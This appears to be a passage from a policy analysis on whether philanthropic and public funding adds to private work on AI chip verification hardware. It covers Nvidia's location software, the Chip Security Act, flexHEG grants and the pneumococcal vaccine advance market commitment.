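- First half of 2025: Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* invited researchers to build a complete ping-based system for leading Nvidia GPUs. Longview, which advises donors, expected to award $2 million to $10 million across this and other hardware projects. An initial prototype already existed, but it relied on the central processor, and its resistance to key theft was still unknown. Applications closed on 6 June.
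- 15 May 2025: Members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Senate version, also from May, which would require security mechanisms in advanced AI chips before export. These could include regular location checks.
- December 2025: Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional location software. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), which carried the story, Nvidia had been demonstrating it privately in recent months.
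- 26 March 2026: A House committee approved the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links its new urgency to an indictment the week before, which accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.
- 30 November 2026: Nvidia announced that it would require its software, now called Fleet Intelligence, at firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips. The software covered more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold.

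*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that Congress was still negotiating in mid-November whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

### Did the grants cause Nvidia's work?

The dates make it unlikely that Longview's grants caused the first version of Nvidia's software. Reuters reported on the software six months after applications closed, and the private demonstrations had begun before that. Longview assessed applications as they arrived, so some projects may have started earlier, but even those would have had little time to influence a product.

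Nvidia also already had most of what it needed for location checks. Its chips could produce attestations, and it was building software to help customers keep track of large fleets of chips. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* quotes a statement to Reuters in which Nvidia described the software as a way to monitor the "health and inventory" of a fleet. Adding a rough location to such software is a fairly small step.

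The earlier research may have mattered more. Nvidia's engineers might have learned from the 2024 report or the prototype. Or the research might have helped persuade Congress that a law was practical, and the prospect of a law might have led Nvidia to spend more, even if nobody there had read the research. When lawmakers introduced the bill, they said that the necessary technology existed, which would have been harder to argue without published work showing how the checks could function.

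These possibilities lead to very different values of the additionality ratio A. Suppose a funder spends $1 million on a prototype and a chip maker then spends $10 million on its own version:

| Effect of the grant | What the company would have spent anyway | A |
|---|---|---|
| Caused the company's work | Nothing | 11 |
| Brought it forward by a year | $10 million, a year later | 11 at first, then 1 |
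| Merely came before it | $10 million at the same time | 1 |

An evaluator who compared spending before and after the grant would get 11 in every row. In the bottom row, an A of 1 could also overstate the grant's value, because the funder may have paid for a second version of a tool that the company was about to release.

### The threat of regulation

A company may build a tool early because it expects a law to require it. This can have a much larger effect than a grant, but it isn't crowding-in because it involves no public spending.

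Nvidia had reasons to hold back. Some customers may distrust a chip that can report its location, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator had summoned the company for questioning about such functions. In a simple model, a company builds the tool if:

**B − L + pD > C**

B is the tool's value to the company from ordinary customers, L is the profit the company loses from customers who distrust the tool, and C is the cost of building it. p is the company's estimate of the chance that a law will require the tool, and D is what the company would lose if the law passed before the tool was ready, for example because exports had to stop for a few weeks.

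A hypothetical company for which B is $12 million, L is $30 million, C is $20 million and D is $200 million would build the tool only if it thought the chance of a law was above 19%. A $2 million grant would lower this threshold to 18%, so it would change the decision only if the company's estimate was between 18% and 19%. A bill that raised the estimate from 10% to 30% would change the decision without any grant. D is likely to be larger for companies that export more, and a larger D makes a grant matter less by comparison.

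Regulatory pressure on location checks began before the bill. Longview's call notes that recent US export controls already suggested ping times as a way for data centres to show compliance. This pressure also predates Longview's grants, so it is harder to credit them with what followed. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* also attributes the industry's growing interest partly to tighter export controls. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* advertises such checks to exporters, so a new grant for a basic location service would now risk displacing private work.

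The clearest sign of political pressure is Nvidia's decision to make the software compulsory for some customers. The company announced this the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that advanced chips had reached China. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Customers' demand for fleet monitoring can explain why Nvidia built the software, but it can't easily explain why Nvidia had to compel some of them to use it, especially since the tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

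On this evidence, customer demand and export controls probably account for most of the development, and political pressure probably accounts for the new requirement. Outside research may have hastened both by making a law look practical, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### Who decides what is feasible?

The threat of regulation can also give a company a reason to understate what it can do. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview, in which Foster said Nvidia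 never put that assurance in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

Feasibility matters because the committee's version of the bill, which Rehman quotes, asks for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date the law takes effect. If only chip makers know what their chips can do, they have a large say in how demanding the rules are. This version also lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including on-site audits, so it would not necessarily require pings.

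A public prototype would weaken that advantage. If a foundation spent $1 million on a ping-based system and let independent experts test it on 1,000 rented GPUs, officials would have evidence that doesn't depend on Nvidia, even if Nvidia already had something better. This may be the best argument for having funded location checks in 2025, and it would apply to other features that a vendor can build but doesn't want the law to require. The grant would need to produce published results, since a private demonstration would give officials no new evidence.

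Regulation may also produce only a version of the technology that suits the vendor. Reuters reported in 2025 that customers install Nvidia's software themselves and that it relies on servers Nvidia runs. CSET recommends that a third party certified by the Commerce Department run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That would improve export controls, but under a treaty, China would have little reason to trust an operator certified by the US government. No chip maker or US regulator has much reason to pay for servers that both countries could trust, so a foundation's money would probably add more if spent on such servers than on further improving Nvidia's software.

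### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Nvidia's internal records would help most. If the company approved the location feature before the relevant export rules and the 2024 report, neither can have caused it. Evidence from outside the company could also help:

| Evidence | If customers were the main cause | If regulation was | If outside research was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the tool | Location is a minor part of fleet monitoring | Features follow the wording of the rules | Code or methods come from the prototype |
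| Other chip makers | Those with similar customers build it too | Those whose exports the rules cover build it | Those in contact with the researchers build it |
| Growth in use | Follows sales of new chips | Jumps around votes and hearings | Follows the release of research tools |

Comparing chip makers would be the most informative of these tests, because all of them can read the same research but the rules affect them differently. If only the companies that expect to fall under the bill build location checks, regulation is more likely the cause than the research. But there are so few large chip makers that one company's unusual choice could mislead an evaluator.

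Some of the internal evidence may become public. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all records relating to the committee's inquiry into smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those records might also show when and why the company began work on location checks. Nobody seems to have asked Nvidia why it wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) notes that Foster did not.

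A funder can collect better evidence by starting before it awards a grant. It could ask the vendor for its product plans in confidence and ask several independent engineers to estimate when the vendor would release the feature without outside help. If the engineers expect a release within a year, the funder should pay only for independent testing. If they expect it in five years and the vendor releases it in two, the funder has some reason to think something sped up the work, though it must still rule out a new law as the cause.

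## Grants for verification hardware built against hostile states

Nvidia might have built its location checks even without outside research. The counterfactual is easier to judge for some other verification problems, because hardly anyone is working on them. Baker and colleagues list 11 unsolved research and infrastructure problems in technical verification and report that most were receiving little or no work in early 2025.

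A government could collude with its chip makers, cloud firms and users, leaving the verifier with no supplier to trust. In interviews with Baker and colleagues, several computer security experts said that this differs from the threats they usually study.

The list overstates the neglect somewhat, because Baker and colleagues chose problems partly because they had received little work relative to their difficulty. They also name exceptions. Chip makers work on hardware security, though arguably not to the standard that verification needs. AI companies presumably estimate how much time and power a workload should take, because this helps them use their chips efficiently. A verifier could use the same estimates to spot undeclared work.

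### Six layers of evidence

Of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe, three rely on people and three need new technology:

| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip signs a record of which code, data and model it used | Makers usually can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data passing between chips, and trusted computers compare them with the declared work | The best taps need redesigned networking hardware |
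| Physical sensors | Power readings show roughly how much computing took place, and trusted chips repeat random parts of the declared work | A small violation could hide within the margin of error |

Replacing flawed chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100s would cost $120 billion. One advantage of taps and sensors is that a data centre could add at least some versions to the chips it already has.

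A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that verifiers are least likely to detect. Suppose verifiers have a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre. The state will build the hidden data centre, so a grant that raises the 90% to 99% achieves almost nothing. The value of better hardware in known data centres therefore depends on someone else looking for hidden ones.

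### Checking that a chip matches its published design

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in a kind of computer code, which software and a factory then turn into layers of transistors and wires. A state could publish a harmless design and manufacture a slightly different chip, perhaps with a hidden circuit that signs false reports. To find the difference, a verifier would:

1. Pick some of the chips at random.
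2. Strip each one layer by layer and scan every layer.
3. Work out the circuit from the scans.
4. Check that the circuit matches the published code.

Baker and colleagues list the matching step as an open problem. Because stripping a chip destroys it, the verifier can examine only a sample. If the state has altered a share f of its chips, a random sample of n chips will include at least one altered chip with this probability:

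**P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If the state altered 10% of its chips, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including an altered chip. If it altered 1%, the verifier would need to sample about 300. At $30,000 per chip, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, the samples would cost about $0.9 million and $9 million, before the cost of scanning. Even if the scans matched the published design perfectly, they would show only that the state built what it published, and experts would still have to search that design for weaknesses.

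A company that buys AI chips has no reason to pay for verification hardware built against hostile states if it trusts the designer to check the factory's work. Even customers who worry about sabotage can usually choose a supplier they trust instead, which costs less. The US Department of Defense, for example, has a programme for buying from trusted chip factories. A state examining its rival's chips doesn't have this option because it can't choose the supplier.

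A funder could start with devices simpler than AI chips, such as power sensors. A leading AI chip has billions of transistors, and its maker would have to reveal valuable trade secrets for others to inspect it. A power sensor could be far simpler, and the state being checked would want to scan it for spying equipment anyway. Methods that worked on sensors might later help with larger chips.

### Analysing the traffic between chips

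When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange intermediate results, so the traffic between them is evidence of what they are doing. If a developer says its chips are answering customers' questions, but a network tap records the kind of data chips exchange during training, the verifier has reason to investigate.

Baker and colleagues pose a harder problem than this example, because the verifier must show that the chips did only the declared work. A state could run a real service for customers on most of the chips and disguise a training run on the rest. The analysis must also protect the developer's secrets, since the traffic may reveal valuable details of the model. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the analysis on a small computer cluster that both sides can secure. The verifier would provide the equipment, and the state being checked would control what information leaves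 the building.

A tap next to an AI chip could capture all of the chip's communications, but it is harder to install because companies keep the design of the networking parts secret or package them with the chip. A tap between racks of servers is easier to install but captures less.

An ordinary data centre owner has little use for such a device. Baker and colleagues point out that anyone who trusts the counters inside a chip doesn't need an external sensor to measure its activity, and much the same applies to taps. A company that rents chips already knows what it is running on them.

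Many customers want traffic that nobody else can read. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) report in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that Amazon was working on network cards that could encrypt all the traffic between its servers. A tap can't analyse encrypted data without the key, so private spending on security could make verification by tap harder. A grant could pay for a way to share keys only with a jointly secured cluster. It would be more useful before data centres install the new cards.

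### Tamper-proof enclosures

Chips and monitoring devices would sit in a building that the opponent controls, so they need protection from their owner. A tamper-proof enclosure might have a fine electrical mesh in its walls. Drilling or cutting changes the mesh's electrical properties, and the device then erases the secret keys it uses to sign reports. The device needs its own power source, or an attacker could unplug it before breaking in.

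Tamper-resistant enclosures for AI chips are difficult to build. Longview Philanthropy asked for enclosures that would fit existing Nvidia GPUs and barely slow them down. Designers would also have to allow for air or liquid cooling and for repairs. Gekker and colleagues note that the usual US standard for tamper resistance was not written explicitly with attacks by states in mind. Leading firms estimate that protection against such attacks would take between 18 months and four years to develop.

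Imperfect protection can still be useful. Longview thinks hardware probably can't stop a state that is willing to break the rules openly, but could deter one that fears being caught. If each attempt to open an enclosure had only a 0.1% chance of leaving evidence that inspectors find, a state that had to open 5,000 enclosures would have a 99.3% chance of being caught at least once. This assumes the risk of each attempt is independent. A state that discovered a reliable way in could use it on all 5,000, so much of a grant's value lies in paying skilled attackers to look for such methods first.

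Companies buy small tamper-resistant modules to store encryption keys, but those modules contain much simpler chips than AI chips, and their owners want the protection to work. A company that buys AI chips for its own use and trusts its staff gains nothing from a tamper-resistant box that stops it from opening its equipment. AI developers who fear that a foreign state will steal their models are a possible exception.

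### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Much of the early grant money went to the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a design that depends on progress on all three problems. Petrie and colleagues describe it as an AI chip sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt the data and sign statements about it.

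If 10,000 chips train a model together, their guarantee processors could pool their records and sign a single statement that the training used less than an agreed amount of computing. The verifier would not learn the exact amount or anything else about the model.

Because the design's software can change, states might begin by checking where chips are and later agree to limit the size of training runs, without replacing any hardware. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. For example, it could shut the AI chip down unless it received an approved software update every three months. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules.

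Enforcement makes the device more powerful, but a government may refuse to install equipment that could let a rival switch off its data centres. Baker and colleagues raise the same concern about compliance locks and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A funder could avoid much of the problem by paying for the signed statements first and waiting to fund enforcement until states ask for it.

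Petrie and colleagues would add their mechanism to AI chips such as GPUs instead of designing a new kind of AI chip. This should keep the public cost down, because Nvidia and its competitors pay to develop the GPUs. The guarantee processor would ideally be a standard, general-purpose processor with an open-source design. Rivals need the design to be open because neither will trust a device whose design is secret if the other built it.

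The report expresses confidence that some version of the design is feasible, but predicts that early versions will compromise on security. ARIA, the British agency behind Scaling Trust, commissioned the report.

### The grants of 2024 and 2025

The first sizeable grant round for flexHEGs opened in 2024. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) invited companies, universities and individuals to apply for a total of $1 million to $4 million. The list of awards that the Survival and Flourishing Fund later published under the same title comes to slightly more than that:

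| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Earendil (two projects, on security layers and standards) | $1,342,000 |
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila, a Canadian AI institute | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 |
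| **Total** | **$4,099,000** |

Three companies received about three-quarters of the money. Jaan Tallinn contributed $2.7 million, all to those companies. The Future of Life Institute's $1 million went entirely to universities and non-profits, and Blake Borgeson gave the remaining $0.4 million. Longterm Wiki, an online database, lists a separate $500,000 grant from Tallinn in 2024 to Saturn Data, also for flexHEG prototypes.

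The fund asked its four advisers to estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation. This comes close to asking about additionality, but an adviser could still give a high score to work that a company would have done anyway. The additionality ratio A was probably close to 1 for most of these grants, because so little other money was available.

The fund wanted prototypes within 12 months and offered to pay extra for early completion. It hoped to move components from levels 2–4 to levels 6–7 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a proven product). Grantees had to publish their work as open source, except for details that would help an attacker defeat tamper detection.

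These targets look optimistic beside a later estimate. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay by a co-author of the flexHEG report for the US think tank IFP (Institute for Progress), proposes spending about $30 million over three years to reach level 5–6. The fund was aiming for greater maturity in a third of the time, with about a seventh of the money. The comparison is not quite fair, because the fund wanted working components and the essay describes a complete system.

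Results so far suggest that the slower estimate was more realistic. In a 2026 report on managing the risks of automated AI research, IFP writes that most promising verification technologies have not yet become working prototypes. This judgement covers the whole field, so it doesn't show that any particular grantee failed. The fund had also invited paper designs and criticism of the flexHEG idea itself, which could be valuable without producing a device.

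Longview Philanthropy followed in 2025 with its plan to award $2 million to $10 million in total. Besides the location checks that Nvidia later offered, it wanted to fund enclosures, sensors, attacks on existing security features, and possibly a new research organisation to build flexHEGs within two or three years. The new organisation alone might have received an amount in that range. Longview preferred methods that data centres could use within five years, ideally through software updates or equipment added to existing Nvidia chips.

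The recipients of Longview Philanthropy's money are harder to identify. Between December 2024 and September 2025, its *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations working on many aspects of AI, and Longview offers the report on those grants to people considering a donation of more than $100,000. In such a small field, publishing a list of funded hardware projects would help other funders avoid paying for the same work.

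### A consortium, DARPA and the NSF

IFP argues that the US government should now do much more. It estimates that "barely 50 people" work on technical AI verification worldwide, even by some optimistic measures. The number depends on whom one counts, and it presumably leaves out most of the engineers who work on chip security at Nvidia or the cloud firms. It proposes three new sources of support:

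- An AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. It would set goals and deadlines, award grants, run prizes and shared test clusters, and coordinate the construction of a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify.
- A DARPA programme to build complete prototypes that resist attack.
- Research funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF) for the underlying science. The NSF could use an existing $1.5 billion initiative for new research organisations, so Congress would not have to provide more money.

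IFP argues for public money on the grounds that the work is "too far from commercialization for industry to solve on its own", though it concedes in a note that industry might manage if the consortium and the government coordinated it. The grant could be small if companies would each contribute chips and engineers once they knew that the others would too, because an office that organised them could attract contributions worth far more than it cost to run. If the companies expect no benefit, the government would have to pay for nearly everything.

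The IFP essay on hardware describes demand throughout the AI industry. Developers want to prove claims about their models, data centre operators want to prove that nobody has altered a workload, and customers want to know which model they are using. The essay nevertheless concludes that companies are unlikely to build the technology themselves, especially in time for the data centres they are constructing over the next few years. Strong demand would make industry more likely to adopt the hardware, but also more likely to have eventually paid for it without public money. The essay's claims about demand and about what companies are likely to build are compatible if the main benefit of public money is speed, or if companies would build something too weak or too secretive for use between states. Advocates of a large programme should say which of these reasons they are relying on, since speed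 matters only if states need the tool soon.

The field's small size limits how fast it can absorb money. At an assumed $250,000 each, 50 specialists would cost $12.5 million a year. A $30 million programme over three years would add $10 million a year, enough to pay for 40 more at current salaries. But if the elasticity of supply were 1, the formula from the discussion of defence research gives only 17 more, with pay rising by 34%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 28. A programme could add more specialists by recruiting from outside the field. Baker and colleagues say that experience in computer security research would be especially useful, and far more than 50 people have it.

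IFP considers a consortium funded only by philanthropists, but thinks government involvement will probably be crucial. Officials could persuade competing AI companies to cooperate and explain which checks an agreement would need, and their presence would give others confidence in the technology. IFP concedes that government involvement might make foreign governments trust the results less, but argues that speed is probably more important.

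That is a reasonable choice for agreements among American companies, but a more serious problem for an agreement with China. US-certified location servers would raise the same problem. Open designs would help, and so would letting Chinese engineers attack the prototypes before anyone settles on a standard. A foundation might find it easier than a US agency would to arrange such tests.

IFP also says the NSF should not spend its limited funds on this work if a new wave of American philanthropy fills the gap.

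### Hardware that nobody adopts

A funded project could work technically and still have no effect if no chip maker or government uses the result. Longview Philanthropy expects that major chip makers may design and manufacture any mechanisms that data centres eventually adopt, so it required applicants to explain how their work would influence the industry. A recent SBIR programme rule addresses the same risk by requiring a commitment from a defence buyer for large awards. That rule would exclude most of this work, since no government has promised to buy verification hardware.

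The chance that a device comes into use is the chance that it works multiplied by the chance that someone adopts a working version. The following figures are hypothetical:

| Situation | Device works | Adoption if it works | Device in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, no grant | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Early, grant for the technology | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Early, grant to promote adoption | 5% | 40% | 2% |
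| Later, no further grant | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Later, grant to promote adoption | 60% | 40% | 24% |

When the device is unlikely to work, research adds 2 percentage points and promoting adoption adds 1. Once it has a 60% chance of working, promoting adoption adds 12 points. The figures fit the order that Baker and colleagues recommend, which is to develop and pilot a mechanism, then have the best available attackers test it, and only then ask companies to manufacture it. They want to save the limited time of expert attackers and chip makers for promising designs.

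The multiplication is probably too pessimistic because it treats adoption as independent of the technology. Governments may be unwilling to discuss a limit that nobody knows how to check, so a working prototype could make an agreement more likely.

Engineers can still make adoption needlessly difficult. An enclosure that doesn't fit a standard server rack or leaves no room for cooling will fail, however well it resists drilling. A few days of advice from data centre operators would cost far less than redesigning the enclosure later.

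### Companies that fear theft by states

AI developers may come to want some of the same hardware for their own protection. A frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and a thief who copies its weights gets most of the benefit. IFP says well-resourced states can already steal weights and that AI companies can't yet prevent it. Petrie and colleagues expect demand for better model security, along with US export controls, to drive much of the development of flexHEG components. If they are right, a grant for those components could displace private money.

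Gekker and colleagues think private spending alone will not reach level 5 on RAND's scale of security levels, which means protection against the most capable states. They estimate that AI companies could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years with their own money. Level 5 would take at least five years and need government help, partly because only governments can offer certain kinds of secure site and counterintelligence support.

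Companies also buy too little protection because much of the harm from a theft would fall on others. IFP cites a RAND estimate that a secure data centre for running models would cost $277 million to $345 million at commercial scale, or $37 million to $50 million for a demonstration. Suppose protection costs $300 million, and a theft would cost the company $2 billion and the country $20 billion. The company will buy protection only if it cuts the risk of theft by more than 15 percentage points, but protection is worth its cost to the country if it cuts the risk by more than 1.5 points. If the reduction falls between those two figures, public money pays for worthwhile protection that the company would not buy. If theft became so likely that protection cut the risk by 20 points, the company would have reason to pay the whole cost itself.

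Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked public–private partnerships for AI security sixth in importance. These could share the cost of secure sites or let government hackers test a company's defences. The survey's disclosure statement lists the partnerships among the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market. But the argument that companies undervalue harm to others doesn't depend on the survey.

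Eighth in the ranking was a secure weight module, a sealed device that would hold a model's weights and do all the computing on them inside. Unlike confidential computing on an ordinary chip, it would have no general operating system to attack, only a narrow channel for questions and answers. Gekker and colleagues expect a complete module to be several years away, and note that it could also support international verification. It has a lot in common with a flexHEG, but protection against theft and verification between states have different requirements:

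| | Protection against theft | Verification between states |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | Foreign spies and disloyal staff | The owner, with its government's help |
| Who controls the keys | The developer or a supplier it trusts | Both states, or a body they both trust |
| Design | Can stay partly secret | Both states must be able to examine it |
| Work to cover | Running finished models | Training as well |

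A developer's own security needs overlap most with those of treaty verification when it runs its model in someone else's data centre, especially abroad. The data centre's owner could then try to steal the model, so the enclosure has to resist whoever has physical control of it, as it would under a treaty. A developer might pay for most of that enclosure itself.

Security and verification can also conflict. IFP recommends keeping its proposed high-security data centre separate from the fully verifiable one, because some verification equipment could give spies or disloyal staff another way in. A developer worried about theft might therefore oppose the network taps that a verifier wants.

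Given the differences in the table, a funder could leave the mesh, the cooling and the manufacturing to companies that want to protect their models, and fund joint control of the keys, a published design, and tests in which the attackers have the owner's full access to the building. Concern about theft creates much less demand for methods of matching a chip to its design or checking traffic against declared work, so grants for those methods are less likely to displace private money, even if AI companies start buying many enclosures.

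## Paying for results: the pneumococcal vaccine commitment and prizes for verification

Grants for enclosures and network taps are push funding, in which the funder pays in advance and loses its money if the work fails. Pull funding, such as a prize or an advance market commitment, pays only for a result, so the developer carries more of that risk. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that meets a stated specification. In 2007, donors pledged $1.5 billion to the first one, for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Evaluators and critics disagree about how much difference the money made.

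### Why a firm may not build what a buyer wants

Suppose a vaccine factory costs $300 million and will make 100 million doses, each of which costs another $1 to produce. The firm needs an average price of $4 to break even. But once it has built the factory, it is better off selling at any price above $1 than not selling at all. If its only customer is a public agency, the agency can offer $1.50, and the firm will accept and lose $250 million. A firm that foresees this won't build the factory, even if the agency would have paid $4 a dose.

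Economists call this the hold-up problem. It can arise without the agency planning it. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) points out that political pressure to cut the price tends to come once a vaccine exists. A treaty inspectorate would have the same power over its suppliers, since nobody else would want most of the equipment they make for it.

An advance market commitment fixes the terms before the firm invests. Donors promise to top up the price of a vaccine that meets the specification, which rewards the firm's investment. In return, the firm agrees to sell the vaccine at close to the cost of production so that it stays affordable.

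*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020), by the same economists, uses a formal model to show that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to market. When a product is years away, the funder mainly needs to encourage research and knows little about whether the idea will work. Once the product is in late trials, the funder can read the results, and the main task is to get firms to build enough factories. However, only the firm knows its costs.

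### How the $1.5 billion commitment worked

Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged the money, and the scheme opened in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries. It covered 73 countries. Makers signed ten-year supply contracts on these terms:

- The maker received $7.00 for each of the first doses. Gavi and the recipient country paid up to $3.50 of this, and the donors' fund paid the rest.
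- Once the maker had received its share of the fund, it had to supply the remaining doses for no more than $3.50, known as the tail price.
- Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a maker that promised X million doses a year got X/200 of the fund.

The last rule was meant to encourage large factories. At $3.50 a dose, $1.5 billion would subsidise about 429 million doses. Without the rule, a lone manufacturer producing 30 million doses a year could have collected the whole fund in about 14 years, and building a bigger factory would only have let it collect the money sooner. The rule limited a manufacturer producing 30 million doses a year to 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

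A contract of that size covered 300 million doses over its life. The maker sold about 64 million of them at $7.00 and the other 236 million at up to $3.50, for a total of $1.275 billion, or $4.25 a dose. The donors' fund therefore supplied only about 18% of the maker's income. Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, which covers all the contracts, gives the figures behind this table:

| Maker | Doses promised per year | Share of the fund | Money | Lowest tail price |
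|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 93 million | 46.5% | $697.5 million | $2.90 |
| GSK | 72 million | 36% | $540 million | $3.05 |
| Serum Institute of India | 10 million | 5% | $75 million | $2.00 |
| Unallocated in June 2020 | – | 12.5% | $187.5 million | – |

The commitment was conditional and guaranteed few purchases. *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines*, Dalberg's 2013 evaluation for Gavi, notes that makers would get the subsidy only if countries ordered the vaccine and Gavi could raise the money for the tail price. Gavi guaranteed to buy 20%, 15% and 10% of a contract's yearly amount in its first, second and third years. For a contract of 30 million doses a year, the guarantee covered 13.5 million of the 300 million doses in total. Makers said they considered it irrelevant, according to a second evaluation, Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment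 Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015).

### Did more children get the vaccine?

By 2016, 60 of the 73 countries were using the vaccine, and makers were supplying more than 160 million doses a year. By 2018, nearly half the children in these countries were getting all three doses, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. Kremer and his co-authors estimate that 700,000 lives were saved.

These figures describe the effect of the vaccine. To estimate the effect of the commitment, Kremer and colleagues compared the vaccine with one for rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi paid for both over a similar period, but the rotavirus vaccine had no advance market commitment. For each year after a vaccine's introduction, they divided its coverage in Gavi countries by its coverage worldwide. The pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the worldwide rate almost five years sooner than the rotavirus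 vaccine did.

They then used the gap to estimate how many more children were vaccinated. Suppose that in one year the ratio was 0.9 for the pneumococcal vaccine and 0.4 for rotavirus, worldwide pneumococcal coverage was 40%, and Gavi countries had 80 million infants. The estimate for that year would be 0.5 × 0.4 × 80 million, or 16 million more children. Adding up the actual figures to 2018 gave 67 million more children vaccinated and over 12 million years of healthy life saved.

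A comparison with one other vaccine is weak evidence of what would have happened without the commitment, and Kremer and his co-authors, who helped design the scheme, say they "lack a valid counterfactual". Boston Consulting Group lists other reasons for the fast rollout, including a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization (WHO) and earlier campaigns about the disease. Twenty-six countries had applied for the vaccine before the scheme approved any product. Gavi's final evaluation found it plausible that demand would have been high without the commitment.

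Kremer and his co-authors reply that the vaccine is so cost-effective that even a small chance of speeding it up would justify the scheme. Their figures allow a rough check. By 2018, Gavi had allocated $1.24 billion of the fund. The extra children would have needed about 200 million doses, at roughly $4.50 each for the tail price and delivery. The share of the 67 million that the commitment must have caused, for the money to be well spent, depends on what else it could have bought:

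| Cost of a year of healthy life from the best alternative | Share the commitment must have caused |
|---|---|
| $1,638 (WHO's line for "highly cost-effective" in these countries) | 6% |
| $500 | 23% |
| $150 | More than 100% |

The check leaves out benefits after 2018, so the true thresholds are lower. Even so, the reply is strong when the commitment is compared with an ordinary health programme but weak when it is compared with the very best ones. A verification funder with several good projects to choose from is closer to the second case, so it can't justify a commitment just by showing that the technology would be valuable.

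### The case that the money changed little

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) makes the additionality objection in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020). A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and poor countries lacked it because of its price. The commitment was meant partly to speed up research, but it targeted a disease for which the research was largely done.

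Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that the scheme sped up the development of any new vaccine. Pfizer's first vaccine covered too few of the strains common in poor countries, but it was earning nearly $2 billion a year by 2006. When the donors chose pneumococcal disease, Pfizer and GSK already had better vaccines in late trials, and Boston Consulting Group concluded that both would have reached the market anyway.

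Companies would also have built some of the factories without the commitment. GSK decided in 2004 to build its $510 million plant in Singapore, a year before governments announced plans to invest in a pilot. The company was already planning on sales to Gavi countries at about the prices it later received.

If neither the research nor the factory depended on the subsidy, the money went to profit. Dalberg estimated that makers needed a return of 10–20% to take part, and that they earned at least that much in most of its scenarios. A maker with low costs could have earned that return from the $3.50 price without the subsidy, but a maker with high costs could not. Because the scheme set one price for everyone, the subsidy that attracted the high-cost maker also went to the low-cost one.

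MSF adds that 82% of the fund went to two companies that have together earned $56 billion from the vaccine worldwide, and that poor countries still ran short. Shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

### What the subsidy did buy

Defenders answer that a commitment for a nearly finished product should be judged by its effect on supply. Pfizer said the scheme's volume had prompted it to invest $200 million in its Irish plant in 2011. Boston Consulting Group found that both companies expanded further because of the scheme, though it couldn't say by how much. Manufacturers also developed multi-dose vials, which take up less space in rural clinics' refrigerators.

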